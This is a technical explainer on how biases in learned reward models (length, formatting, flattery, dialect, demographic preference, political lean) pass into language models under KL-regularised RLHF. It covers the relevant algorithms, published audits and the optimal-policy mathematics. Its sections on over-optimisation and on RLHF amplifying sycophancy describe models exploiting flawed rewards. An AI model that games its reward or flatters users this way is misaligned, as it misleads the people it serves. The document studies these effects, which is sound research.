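# How biases in learned reward models pass into language models during KL-regularised fine-tuning

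## Fine-tuning a language model against a learned reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce responses that people prefer. People cannot rate the millions of responses that training requires, so developers fit a second model to a limited set of human judgements and train the language model against its scores. Any quirk in those scores becomes part of what the training rewards. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits Ouyang and colleagues with the standard three-stage pipeline of supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists four stages, counting the collection of preference data separately.

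In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. For a language model, the policy π gives a probability distribution π(y|x) over possible responses y to a prompt x. Training moves probability from some responses to others.

### From demonstrations to a reward model

Developers start with a pretrained model, which can continue text, and train it on demonstrations of good answers. They then freeze a copy of the result as the reference policy, π_ref, and measure later changes to the model against it. Some teams freeze the pretrained model instead, as *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes.

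Next, the model writes two responses to the same prompt, and an annotator, human or AI, picks the better one to form a preference pair. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an open training recipe from Amazon, compares three public collections of such pairs. In all three, the preferred responses were longer on average than the rejected ones: 1,055 tokens (words or pieces of words) against 624 in Arena Human Preference, 439 against 373 in HelpSteer3, and 79 against 73 in HH-RLHF. Longer answers may well be better, but pairs like these make it hard to separate the value of the content from its length.

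The reward model r takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Developers usually build it from the fine-tuned language model, with a linear layer on top that outputs the score, as *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes. They fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If A is the preferred response and B the rejected one, the model gives the probability of that preference as

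P(A beats B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t),

and the training loss for the pair is

−log σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)).

When the two scores are equal, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. When A scores 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. Training raises the preferred response's score relative to the other's until the predicted probabilities match the annotators' choices.

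The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Adding 10 points to the score of every response to one prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so the data determine score differences within a prompt but not the prompt's overall level. These levels can differ widely, as in the scores that Chang and colleagues obtained from one open reward model. Preferred and rejected responses averaged 17.1 and 12.1 in Arena Human Preference, but −4.2 and −8.4 in HH-RLHF. The levels differ by about 20 points, while the gaps between preferred and rejected responses are similar, at 5.0 and 4.2. Looking for a reward bias therefore requires comparing responses to the same prompt, because comparing average scores across prompts mixes the bias with an arbitrary constant.

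Differences in reward are measured in log-odds of being preferred, so a lead of 1 point means odds of about 2.7 to 1. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains the underlying assumption that each response has a latent reward, and that observed choices reflect this reward plus random noise from a Gumbel distribution. A different noise distribution would give a different loss. Bradley-Terry treats disagreement between annotators as random variation around one shared score for each response.

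### The objective and its penalty

In the last stage, reinforcement learning changes the policy so as to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and the reference policy, multiplied by a penalty strength β. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (Tang, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) defines the divergence as the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over responses that the policy generates. It is zero when the two policies assign the same probabilities to responses. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

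A small case shows the size of the numbers. Suppose that on some prompt the reference policy gives a long answer half the time, and that training raises the share to 80% and changes nothing else. The divergence is

0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.193 nats.

If the reward model scores long answers 1 point higher than short ones, increasing the share of long answers by 30 percentage points raises expected reward by 0.3 points. When β is 0.1, the KL penalty for this shift is 0.019, so the objective rises. The objective falls if β is 2, because the penalty is then 0.39, which is more than the gain in reward.

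The penalty exists because the reward model is reliable only near the responses it was fitted on. Far from them, training can produce responses that score well for bad reasons, a failure called over-optimisation. The direction of the divergence suits this purpose because, as Nathan Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the penalty is large where the new model puts substantial probability on text to which the reference model assigns low probability.

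The reward usually arrives once, at the end of the response, while the KL penalty accrues at each token, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) proves that the divergence over a whole response equals the expected sum of the divergences at each token. An average of 0.01 nats per token therefore adds up to 5 nats over a 500-token response, so a training log that shows the per-token figure can make a large divergence look small.

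Papers use different symbols for the penalty strength. Chijiwa, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025) write λ in *Portable Reward Tuning*, and *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) uses τ. Some papers use β for the inverse of the penalty strength, so a large β there means a weak penalty. β is the penalty strength if it multiplies the KL term, and the inverse if it multiplies the reward.

The scale of the reward matters too, because multiplying every score by ten has the same effect on the best policy as dividing the KL coefficient β by ten. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a controlled study of the small open model OLMo 2 1B, lists a KL coefficient of 0.01 and a reward of ten times the checker's score, which is equivalent to a coefficient of 0.001 on the unscaled score.

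### PPO, GRPO, DPO and best-of-N

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) optimises the KL-regularised objective directly. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm subtracts β times the log-ratio from the reward. A second network, the critic, predicts the reward, and PPO raises the probability of responses that score above the prediction. PPO also clips the ratio between the updated policy's probabilities and those of the policy that generated the samples, which removes the incentive to move further in one round. The KL penalty is separate from this clipping and measures distance from the frozen reference. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* compares PPO with its own, differently built algorithm across a range of penalty strengths on two datasets. The two reached very similar rewards at the same KL, so the trade-off between reward and KL seems to depend more on the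 objective than on the optimiser.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does not use a critic. It samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares each reward with the others in the group (*Rewarding the Unlikely*, 2025). Subtracting the group's mean reward also removes the arbitrary constant that the Bradley-Terry model leaves undetermined. Many versions then divide by the group's standard deviation, which can magnify a small bias. Chang and colleagues calculated that in a group of 16, one response that beats 15 equal ones is reinforced equally strongly whether its reward is higher by 1.0 or 0.1. By the same arithmetic, a slight bonus for an irrelevant feature can produce a full-sized update when the responses otherwise score alike. In a paired test that Chang and colleagues ran on their search agent, the version without the division did better at every matched evaluation.

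GRPO usually adds the KL penalty to the loss as a separate term. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) proves that the usual form of this term does not, on average, give the gradient of the stated objective. A simpler estimator, the plain log-ratio, is correct inside the reward but provides no KL regularisation when placed in the loss. To correct the mismatch in GRPO's usual term, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reweights it by the ratio between the current policy and the policy that generated the samples. Two training recipes with the same KL coefficient β may therefore constrain their models differently.

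Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips both the separate reward model and the sampling. The KL-regularised objective has an exact best policy, and rearranging its formula expresses the reward through the log-ratio between that policy and the reference. *SP^2DPO* (2026) gives the steps. Substituting the log-ratio into the Bradley-Terry loss yields

−log σ(β log[π(A|x)/π_ref(A|x)] − β log[π(B|x)/π_ref(B|x)]).

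The normalising constant depends only on the prompt, so it cancels. This leaves ordinary supervised training on preference pairs, and a bias in the pairs can pass into the policy with no separate reward model to inspect. The β values also need careful reading here. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, uses a seemingly large DPO β of 5, but its loss divides each log-ratio by the response's length, so the effective multiplier for a 500-token response is 0.01.

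Best-of-N involves no training. A system samples N responses from the reference policy and returns the one that the reward model scores highest. It has no β, but N plays a similar role, and the KL divergence follows from N alone. If no two responses tie, a response whose score beats a fraction u of the reference policy's responses becomes N·u^(N−1) times as likely. Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the selected responses gives

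KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

The true value is lower when there are ties. Best-of-N can apply a known amount of optimisation pressure to a reward model without the complications of a training run.

### Which recipes still use the KL term

The KL penalty is optional in training recipes from 2025 and 2026. *Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026), the report on a Hebrew language model, lists a KL penalty in its GRPO training. DeepSeek's developers found that the best penalty strength varies by domain, and that mathematics can do better with a weak penalty or none. Chang and colleagues set the KL coefficient to zero for reasoning but restored a small one for their search agent. The search agent's entropy, a measure of how random its outputs are, rose from 0.72 to 1.12 without the penalty but only to 0.94 with it.

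Other projects leave out the KL term. *Yuan3.0 Flash* (2026) builds on DAPO, a variant of GRPO without a KL penalty. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics problems, omits the term because the policy and reference model together did not fit in the memory of the two available GPUs. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) reports five runs with neither a KL nor an entropy term.

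| Recipe and stage | KL coefficient | Other settings that restrain the updates |
|---|---|---|
| *Dicta-LM 3.0*, GRPO | 0.01 | learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Chang and colleagues, reasoning | 0 | clip range of 0.001 below and 0.002 above |
| Chang and colleagues, coding | 0, later 10⁻⁶ | clip range of 0.002 below and 0.003 above |
| Chang and colleagues, search agent | 0.001 | two updates per batch of samples |
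| *Yuan3.0 Flash* | none | clipping in both directions |
| *Aryabhata 2* | none | clipping with a separate upper threshold |
| *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* | none | importance weight clipped to between 0 and 4; small adapter trained |

Clipping is a weak restraint because it limits only the incentive to move within each round, and each round starts from where the last one ended. If a token's probability can grow by 20% per round, ten rounds can multiply it by about six. Without a KL term, nothing in the objective pulls the policy back toward the starting model, so the learning rate and the number of updates determine how far it moves.

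Most of these KL-free runs also use rewards from programs that check an answer or run tests, which leave less room for bias than a learned reward model does. There is less evidence from runs with learned rewards. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes RLHF runs that collapsed early and that a KL coefficient of 0.001 helped to stabilise. With a stronger reward model of 72 billion parameters, training was stable even without the KL term and two other safeguards, and benchmark results were comparable or slightly better. Those benchmarks measure capability, so they do not show whether the policy picked up the reward model's biases more strongly without the penalty.

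A KL term does not guarantee stability. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) reports that a KL coefficient of 0.001 failed to prevent collapse and lowered peak accuracy in runs whose samples came from a badly out-of-date policy. By contrast, *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO collapsed under sparse rewards without its KL penalty, which had a coefficient of 0.04. That coefficient was 40 times as large, and the penalty measured distance from the policy that had generated the samples, so it worked more like clipping.

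DeepSeek has since moved further from the classic pipeline. *DeepSeek V4* reports replacing scalar reward models, for tasks that are hard to verify, with a generative reward model, a language model that judges responses against written criteria. It also reports replacing the final mixed round of reinforcement learning with distillation, in which one student model learns to match more than ten specialist teachers. The student's loss is again a KL divergence, but it pulls the student towards the teachers rather than back to a starting model. The specialists were still trained with GRPO, so a bias in the generative reward model can pass through them to the student.

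### How far the policy moves

Reports usually give the KL coefficient but not the divergence that the finished model reached. The coefficient alone does not determine the divergence, which also depends on the reward's scale and the length of training. *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) fine-tunes a model against a sentiment classifier and separately compares runs with a KL below 5, which means 5 nats if it used natural logarithms, the usual choice. This reference point comes from one small task and is no guide to long reasoning runs.

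For best-of-N the formula supplies the values:

| N | KL from the reference policy, in nats |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 3.17 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 |

A KL divergence of a few nats allows a large change in behaviour. If a feature appears in a fraction p of the reference policy's responses, making it appear in every response requires a KL divergence of at least ln(1/p) nats from that policy. Five nats are enough to take a feature from about one response in 150 to every response.

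### What counts as bias in a reward model

Researchers use the word bias for several faults in a reward model, and these faults behave differently under training. One is a score tied to a feature that should not matter, such as length, flattery or a confident tone. The size of this bias is the reward gap, which is the average score of responses with the feature minus the average score of those without it, on the same prompt and at equal quality. Chang and colleagues accidentally produced a similar fault in a stage that scored responses against checklists. When they added about ten items per prompt for optional content, the policy began to write long, redundant answers that covered as many items as possible.

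A reward model can also treat demographic groups unequally, which is a different fault, although the same mathematics can describe it. The model might score a story about a male surgeon above the same story about a female one, or give a lower score to an answer because it is written in a minority dialect. It might also rank responses less accurately on the questions that one group tends to ask. Members of that group would then get worse answers, even though no response mentions them.

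Random error has no such pattern. A reward model scores some responses too high and others too low for reasons unrelated to any identifiable feature, and across many responses these errors cancel, leaving no reward gap. They can still do damage, because training favours high scores, including those that are high by chance. Collecting more preference pairs of the same kind reduces random error but leaves the two systematic faults, irrelevant features and unequal treatment, in place.

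## Which biases audits have found in reward models

Researchers audit a reward model by having it score a prepared set of responses and looking for patterns in the scores, without training a policy. The simplest design compares two versions of one response that differ in a single feature. Researchers have also had a reward model score every word in its vocabulary, and compared a reward model's choices with those of different groups of people.

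### Values inherited from the base model

Developers build a reward model from a language model, so it may keep some of what that model learned in pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ten leading open reward models, six built on Meta's Llama 3 family and four on Google's Gemma 2. The researchers used 54 prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", half of which asked for the worst thing instead. The reward models scored 263 possible answers, taken from a psychological dictionary that covers two kinds of value, agency (individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills") and communion (relationships, such as "love" and "friends"). The researchers ranked the scores within each prompt to remove the arbitrary constant that Bradley-Terry training leaves in them.

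The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. For prompts about the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. Both families score communion words highly, so the differences are relative. The ten top-scoring answers included, on average, five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama-based models.

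*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) examined how ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies. One developer had trained two of the models on the same preference data, one built on Gemma and the other on Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the Llama-based model to variants of "Freedom".

To find the source of the difference, Christian and colleagues calculated the log probabilities that the language models themselves, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, assign to 82 of the dictionary's nouns as answers to the same prompts. Llama again ranked agency words higher, while Gemma ranked communion words higher. This held for both the instruction-tuned and the purely pretrained versions, so the difference existed before any fine-tuning on human preferences.

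A second method uses the algebra behind DPO, in which the log-ratio between two policies acts as a reward. The team treated Llama as if it were a fine-tuned version of Gemma and asked what reward would have produced it. Raw log-ratios are largest for junk tokens that neither model would ever write, so they weighted each one by the token's average probability:

½(p + q) × (log q − log p),

where p is Gemma's probability for the token and q is Llama's. As a check, they fine-tuned Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, and the measure put all ten at the top of its list. Between the original Gemma and Llama, "Freedom" had the highest score of about 85,500 tokens and "Love" the second lowest. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, and the gap mostly widened as the models got larger.

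To test whether preference training removes the difference, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the two small base models, with identical data and settings, and saved a copy every 1,000 steps. On 77,000 preference pairs from Skywork, a developer of open reward models, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed for about a third of the run, and then stopped narrowing. In runs on 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from a different collection, the gap depended on the amount of data but little on its source, and it took roughly 100,000 pairs to mitigate the gap between Llama and Gemma.

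More data did not always remove these differences. Reward models built on Qwen, Alibaba's model family, still differed from the other two after 100,000 pairs. A published pair of Llama and Gemma reward models showed a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, but their training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text and may preserve its values too. One-word answers are a narrow test, but the 2025 study found similar patterns in answers of up to nine tokens. If a team builds both its policy and its reward model on Llama, the two may share a leaning, which the KL penalty will not correct because the reference policy has it too.

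### Gender, race and dialect

Preference data can also override the biases a reward model inherits from its base model. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) compared answers that were identical except for a short opening statement, such as "I am a woman." They trained a reward model from Llama 2 7B on answers from a legal-advice forum, using upvotes as the preference labels. It chose the answer with "I am a woman." over the plain answer in 98.8% of cases, and over the answer with "I am a man." in 90%. It chose "I am black." over "I am white." in 79% of cases. These biases are in the opposite direction to those researchers usually report.

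These percentages show how often one version scores higher, not by how much. A bonus of only 0.01 points would win every comparison between otherwise identical answers. Here the bonus was large enough to change some rankings between different answers. Adding "I am a woman." to the worse answer lowered the model's accuracy by up to 18 percentage points.

Before preference training, the base models that Kumar and colleagues tested had different preferences among the statements. After training on the forum data, their preferences were similar. This suggests that the data were the source, whereas Christian and colleagues point to pretraining. Both can be right if the base model's preferences survive mainly where the preference data provide little signal. Forum votes may provide a strong signal about personal statements, while few preference pairs compare "freedom" with "love". The direction of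 the bias also depends on the dataset, since the models scored the plain answers highest after training on Anthropic's collection of machine-written responses.

Dialect is a more natural test, since people do write in it. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) audited 17 reward models on African American Language and on what the paper calls White Mainstream English. It took 1,843 examples from RewardBench, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher, and used rules to translate the prompts and responses into African American Language. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average and by 7 at most, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. When a prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, one reward model scored the refusal higher in mainstream English but scored the response that gave out a PIN higher after translation.

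Mire and colleagues also compared the scores of the two versions of each response directly. All 17 models scored the mainstream version higher, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. Even when the prompt was in African American Language, all 17 scored a mainstream reply above one in that dialect.

The results differed on 2,365 human-written texts with human translations, where six models scored the mainstream version higher, nine scored the African American Language version higher, and two showed no significant difference. The rule-based translations change spellings to imitate pronunciation, and speakers of the dialect rated their naturalness at only about 3 out of 5 in earlier validation work. Some of the large gap may therefore be a penalty for odd spelling. The human-written texts are also an imperfect test, because they are mostly social media posts that the models had to score without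 a prompt. The loss of accuracy is the more reliable result, since both responses in each comparison went through the same translation.

### Whose preferences the scores match

In *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) measured how often nine reward models agreed with the choices of real users. They used PRISM, a dataset in which about 1,500 people from many countries rated chatbot responses and described themselves. For each attribute participants reported, they calculated the difference in agreement between the highest and lowest groups.

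| Attribute | Largest gap in agreement between groups, in percentage points (range over nine models) | Models with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8–16.1 | 8 |
| English proficiency | 4.2–11.1 | 4 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5–8.4 | 9 |
| Location | 2.7–8.1 | 8 |
| Gender | 0.8–5.6 | 4 |
| Age | 1.0–5.4 | 8 |

The gap between the highest and lowest groups tends to be larger when an attribute has many groups or very small ones, which may explain part of the gap for religion. One model's 10.1-point gap between religions was not statistically significant. The differences by ethnicity are smaller but more consistent.

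In a second test, Li and colleagues had language models such as GPT-4o answer controversial questions as a member of each group, then scored the answers. Non-religious answers averaged −6.3, compared with −7.2 for Buddhist and folk-religious ones. Answers written as a non-binary person averaged −6.0, compared with −5.6 for men and −5.5 for women. The scored answers reflect the language models' impressions of each group, and real members might answer quite differently.

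Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, treated academic fields as social groups. They collected 2,000 paper titles and abstracts from each of eight fields and used eight reward models to score each abstract as a response to a request to write it. Average scores differed significantly for 23 to 26 of the 28 pairs of fields, depending on the model. However, these averages come from different prompts, and Bradley-Terry training leaves the overall level of scores for each prompt arbitrary, so the differences are weak evidence of unfairness to any group.

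### Length, formatting and tone

Reward models are known for favouring long answers, but some recent ones favour short ones. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, audited four recent reward models and an older one built on DeBERTa, a small language model. For each school mathematics problem they prepared a wrong answer (184 words on average), a concise correct answer (171) and a padded correct answer (477). The older model did no better than chance at scoring the concise correct answer above the wrong one, but it usually scored the padded correct answer above the wrong one. Several of the newer models were less accurate when the correct answer was padded, sometimes scoring the shorter wrong answer above it. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

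The sign of a length bias can also depend on how one measures it. One of the models that penalised padding still had a positive correlation of 0.27 between length and score on a broad benchmark, where longer responses may be better. A matched design avoids confusing the effect of length with that of quality.

When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before the correct answer, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five reward models also scored confident wrong answers above hesitant wrong ones. Changing the order of the answer options changed results by 2% to 28%, and the models scored agreement with a user's wrong answer above the correct answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Scores correlated weakly with how closely a text resembled the writing of particular language models, at about 0.1 on average and 0.2 to 0.4 for some of them.

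Deciding whether a preference is a bias requires knowing what people prefer. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) collected human judgements on the same pairs of responses that they gave to the models. They audited four reward models trained on Skywork's data and three commercial language models acting as judges. A language model rewrote each response to add length, list structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness, then rewrote it again to remove that feature. Both versions in a pair had been rewritten, so side effects of rewriting should largely cancel.

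The reward models chose the structured version in 89.5% of pairs and the longer one in 60.1%. People also liked lists, and the models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of the structure pairs, compared with more than half of the pairs for jargon and for vagueness. Across all five features, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases.

Newer benchmarks deliberately include comparisons in which the better answer is shorter or less formatted. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes the design of RM-Bench, which presents correct and incorrect answers in three styles (short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting). A reward model that relies on style does well when the correct answer is the more elaborate one and badly when the incorrect answer is. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses 1,000 real comparisons in which people rejected a response that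 was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much formatting. A drawback of this selection is that some of the votes will be careless or unusual, and a reward model that judged quality well would be scored as wrong on them.

### Political lean

*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) scored paired left-leaning and right-leaning statements and found a left-leaning bias in nearly all the reward models tested. Left-leaning statements scored higher on climate, energy and labour unions, but right-leaning ones scored higher on taxes. Reward models trained specifically to recognise true statements also leaned left overall. The researchers tried to rule out political content in the truthfulness data and accidental links between truth and writing style as explanations, but did not identify the source of the bias. Pretraining is one possible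 source, given what Christian and colleagues found later, but none of these studies has traced the political lean in the same way.

### How labelling puts bias into the scores

Even a mild preference among annotators can create a reward bias. In 2,500 examples from the Skywork data, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that annotators chose the structured response 65.5% of the time when only one of the two had structure. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these rates correspond to reward gaps of 0.64 and 0.18 points if the responses are otherwise equal. A reward model that learned the first gap as a fixed bonus would score the structured response higher in every otherwise equal pair, which may help explain how a 65.5% preference in the labels became an 89.5% preference in the audit. Some of the annotators' preference may have been for better content that happened to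 be structured, but the labels alone do not separate the two.

Mire and colleagues found little African American Language in the preference datasets used to train the models they audited, and suggest that this partly explains the models' loss of accuracy.

Annotators' working conditions could add another bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that annotators under sustained stress judge responses differently, for instance favouring those that offer immediate emotional validation. In the paper's example, stress affects 20% of the labels and makes annotators 15 percentage points more likely to choose such a response. This moves the overall preference for these responses from 50% to 53%, and a reward model that fits it exactly gives them a reward 0.12 points higher than the alternatives.

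Hiring more annotators would not remove this shift if they work under the same conditions. The shift could also be hard to detect. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200 and their judgements within a group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent people. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, and they say the size of the effect in real systems is unmeasured. Most evidence of strain comes from content moderation, not from ranking chatbot responses. The most direct test would check whether annotators' preferences change as they see more distressing material, which requires records that the companies hold.

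### From constructed pairs to the policy's own responses

A reward gap matters in training only if the policy's responses differ in the feature. Suppose a reward model adds 2 points for a numbered list. If the reference policy uses lists in half of its answers to a prompt, training can raise that share. If it always uses them, every response gets the same bonus, so the bonus has no effect. If it almost never uses them, training has few examples to reinforce. An audit on constructed pairs would report the same 2-point gap in all three cases, so the gap alone doesn't show how much training can amplify the bias. This limitation applies to the 98.8% result of Kumar and colleagues, because a language model rarely opens legal advice with "I am a woman."

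Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, prove a general version of this for attempts to remove a bias from a reward model. They construct four cases that differ only in the reference policy, with the same reward model, correction, penalty strength and audit data. Every possible audit score is identical across the four, even for an auditor who knows the true quality of each response. After optimisation, the correction improves quality in two cases, though in one of these it also shifts another irrelevant feature. In the other two it lowers quality, either by moving the optimisation pressure to another feature or by overcorrecting. Audit scores therefore cannot guarantee an outcome, though the proof does not show how often they mislead in practice.

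Lamparth and colleagues tested a published correction for length bias on five reward models. When they pooled responses to many prompts, the average absolute correlation between length and score fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Within individual prompts, however, the four newer models ended up giving shorter responses higher scores, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before. The within-prompt correlation is the relevant one for best-of-N and reinforcement learning, because both choose among responses to the same prompt.

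They recommend testing a correction with at least two reference policies, using best-of-N or training. Best-of-N takes less work, because an auditor only has to compare how often the feature appears in the chosen responses with how often it appears in the full sample.

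## How a reward bias changes the best policy under a KL penalty

Because the KL-regularised objective has an exact solution, three numbers can be enough to calculate the result of ideal training. They are the size of the reward bias, which an audit measures, the frequency of the affected feature in samples from the reference policy, and the penalty strength β.

### The optimal policy

For one prompt, the task is to choose probabilities π(y) that add up to 1 and maximise

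Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)).

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves this with a Lagrange multiplier c, an extra unknown that keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero gives

r(y) − β [ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + 1] + c = 0.

Rearranging this gives

ln π(y) = ln π_ref(y) + r(y)/β + constant,

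where the constant is the same for every response. Exponentiating both sides and rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 gives the optimal policy:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's responses.

A zero derivative does not by itself prove that this is the maximum. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a proof that needs only one fact, that a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only between identical distributions. Written in terms of π*, the objective equals

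β ln Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on π, so the best policy is π = π*, which makes the second term zero. Physicists know the formula for π* as the Boltzmann distribution. Control theorists derived it in the 2000s, and according to Dymetman, language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

Under this formula, adding the same number to every score for a prompt changes Z but not the policy, so the arbitrary constant left by Bradley-Terry fitting does not affect it. A response that the reference policy never produces keeps a probability of zero, however high its score. For any two other responses, fine-tuning multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by exp(score difference/β).

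### A fixed bonus for one feature

Suppose that a share p of the reference policy's responses has some irrelevant feature, and that the reward model adds b points to each of them. Suppose also that the rest of the score varies in the same way with and without the feature, so that the average of exp(rest of the score/β) is the same number M in both groups. Before normalisation, the optimal policy gives responses with the feature a total weight of p × exp(b/β) × M, and the others a total of (1 − p) × M. Dividing one by the other cancels M:

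new odds = old odds × exp(b/β).

If a feature appears in 10% of reference responses and adds 0.5 points to the reward, its odds start at 1 to 9. When β is 0.5, the best policy multiplies those odds by e, or about 2.72, which raises the feature's share to about 23%. When β is 0.1, the factor is about 148 and the share is about 94%.

| Penalty strength β | Factor applied to the odds | Share of responses with the feature | KL from the reference policy if nothing else in the reward varies, in nats |
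|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65 | 15% | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 2.72 | 23% | 0.07 |
| 0.2 | 12.2 | 58% | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 148 | 94% | 1.96 |
| 0.05 | 22,026 | 99.96% | 2.30 |

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a bonus of 0.5 points means that annotators choose the response with the feature over an otherwise equal one 62% of the time, at odds of 1.65 to 1. The optimal policy multiplies the feature's original odds by the annotators' odds raised to the power 1/β, which is 1.65 at β = 1 and about 150 at β = 0.1. Bharadwaj and colleagues' labels imply a gap of 0.18 points for jargon, where annotators were close to indifferent. At β = 0.1, a bonus of that size would take a feature from 10% to about 40% of responses.

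### What the penalty charges for

Moving the feature from 10% to 94% is cheap. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning with noisy rewards, splits the KL divergence into one term for the shift between two groups of responses and further terms for changes within each group. If nothing else in the reward varies, the policy keeps the relative probabilities within each group as they were, and only the first term remains:

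0.943 × ln(0.943/0.1) + 0.057 × ln(0.057/0.9) = 1.96 nats.

At β = 0.1, this adds 0.20 points of penalty and 0.42 points of reward. Even reaching 100% would require a KL divergence of only ln 10, or 2.30 nats.

Every number in the table would stay the same if the feature were a correct answer instead of a numbered list, with the same starting share and the same bonus. The penalty depends only on how far the probabilities move, not on whether the change is a bias or an improvement.

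Weakening the penalty can therefore increase a biased behaviour much more than it improves quality. Suppose that half of the reference responses are correct, that correctness earns 2 points of reward, and that the irrelevant feature is equally common in correct and incorrect responses. At β = 0.5, the optimal policy is correct 98% of the time and uses the feature in 23% of responses. Lowering β to 0.1 raises correctness by less than two percentage points but raises use of the feature by 71 percentage points, to 94%. Once the behaviour with the larger reward gap is close to its maximum, most of the remaining change comes from behaviours with smaller gaps.

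These properties hold for the exact optimum, which real training only approximates. With a KL coefficient of 0.001, as in some of the recipes described earlier, a half-point bonus would multiply the odds by e^500, and no run gets near that. A run that stops after a few nats of KL divergence probably resembles the optimum for some larger β. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when a model cannot represent the ideal policy, a small β can push it to concentrate on a few high-scoring responses. The model then loses the reference policy's variety among responses with equal scores, which the ideal policy would have kept.

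### Amplification as a covariance

Real reward models rarely add the same bonus to every response with a feature. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, drop that assumption. Their subject is sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a false belief that the user has stated or implied, but their first theorems apply to any behaviour that can be measured by a bounded number g(y). In their notation β is the inverse of the penalty strength. With β as the penalty strength, the first theorem reads

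E_π*[g] − E_ref[g] = Cov_ref(g, exp(r/β)) / Z.

The proof starts by writing w for the weight exp(r/β), so that Z is the reference policy's average of w. The optimal policy's average of g is then E_ref[g × w] / E_ref[w]. Subtracting E_ref[g] gives (E_ref[g × w] − E_ref[g] × E_ref[w]) / E_ref[w], whose numerator is the covariance of g and w under the reference policy. The result is exact at every penalty strength. A behaviour becomes more common if and only if it correlates positively with w among the reference policy's responses.

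Evolutionary biologists call this the Price equation. In their use of it, natural selection changes the average of a trait by the covariance between the trait and relative fitness. Here, responses correspond to organisms and w/Z to relative fitness. *The Price equation program* (2018) relates the equation to several other fields.

For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the covariance simplifies. Let p be the share of reference responses that agree with the user, m₁ the average weight of the agreeing responses and m₀ the average weight of the correcting ones. Then

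change in the share that agrees = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z.

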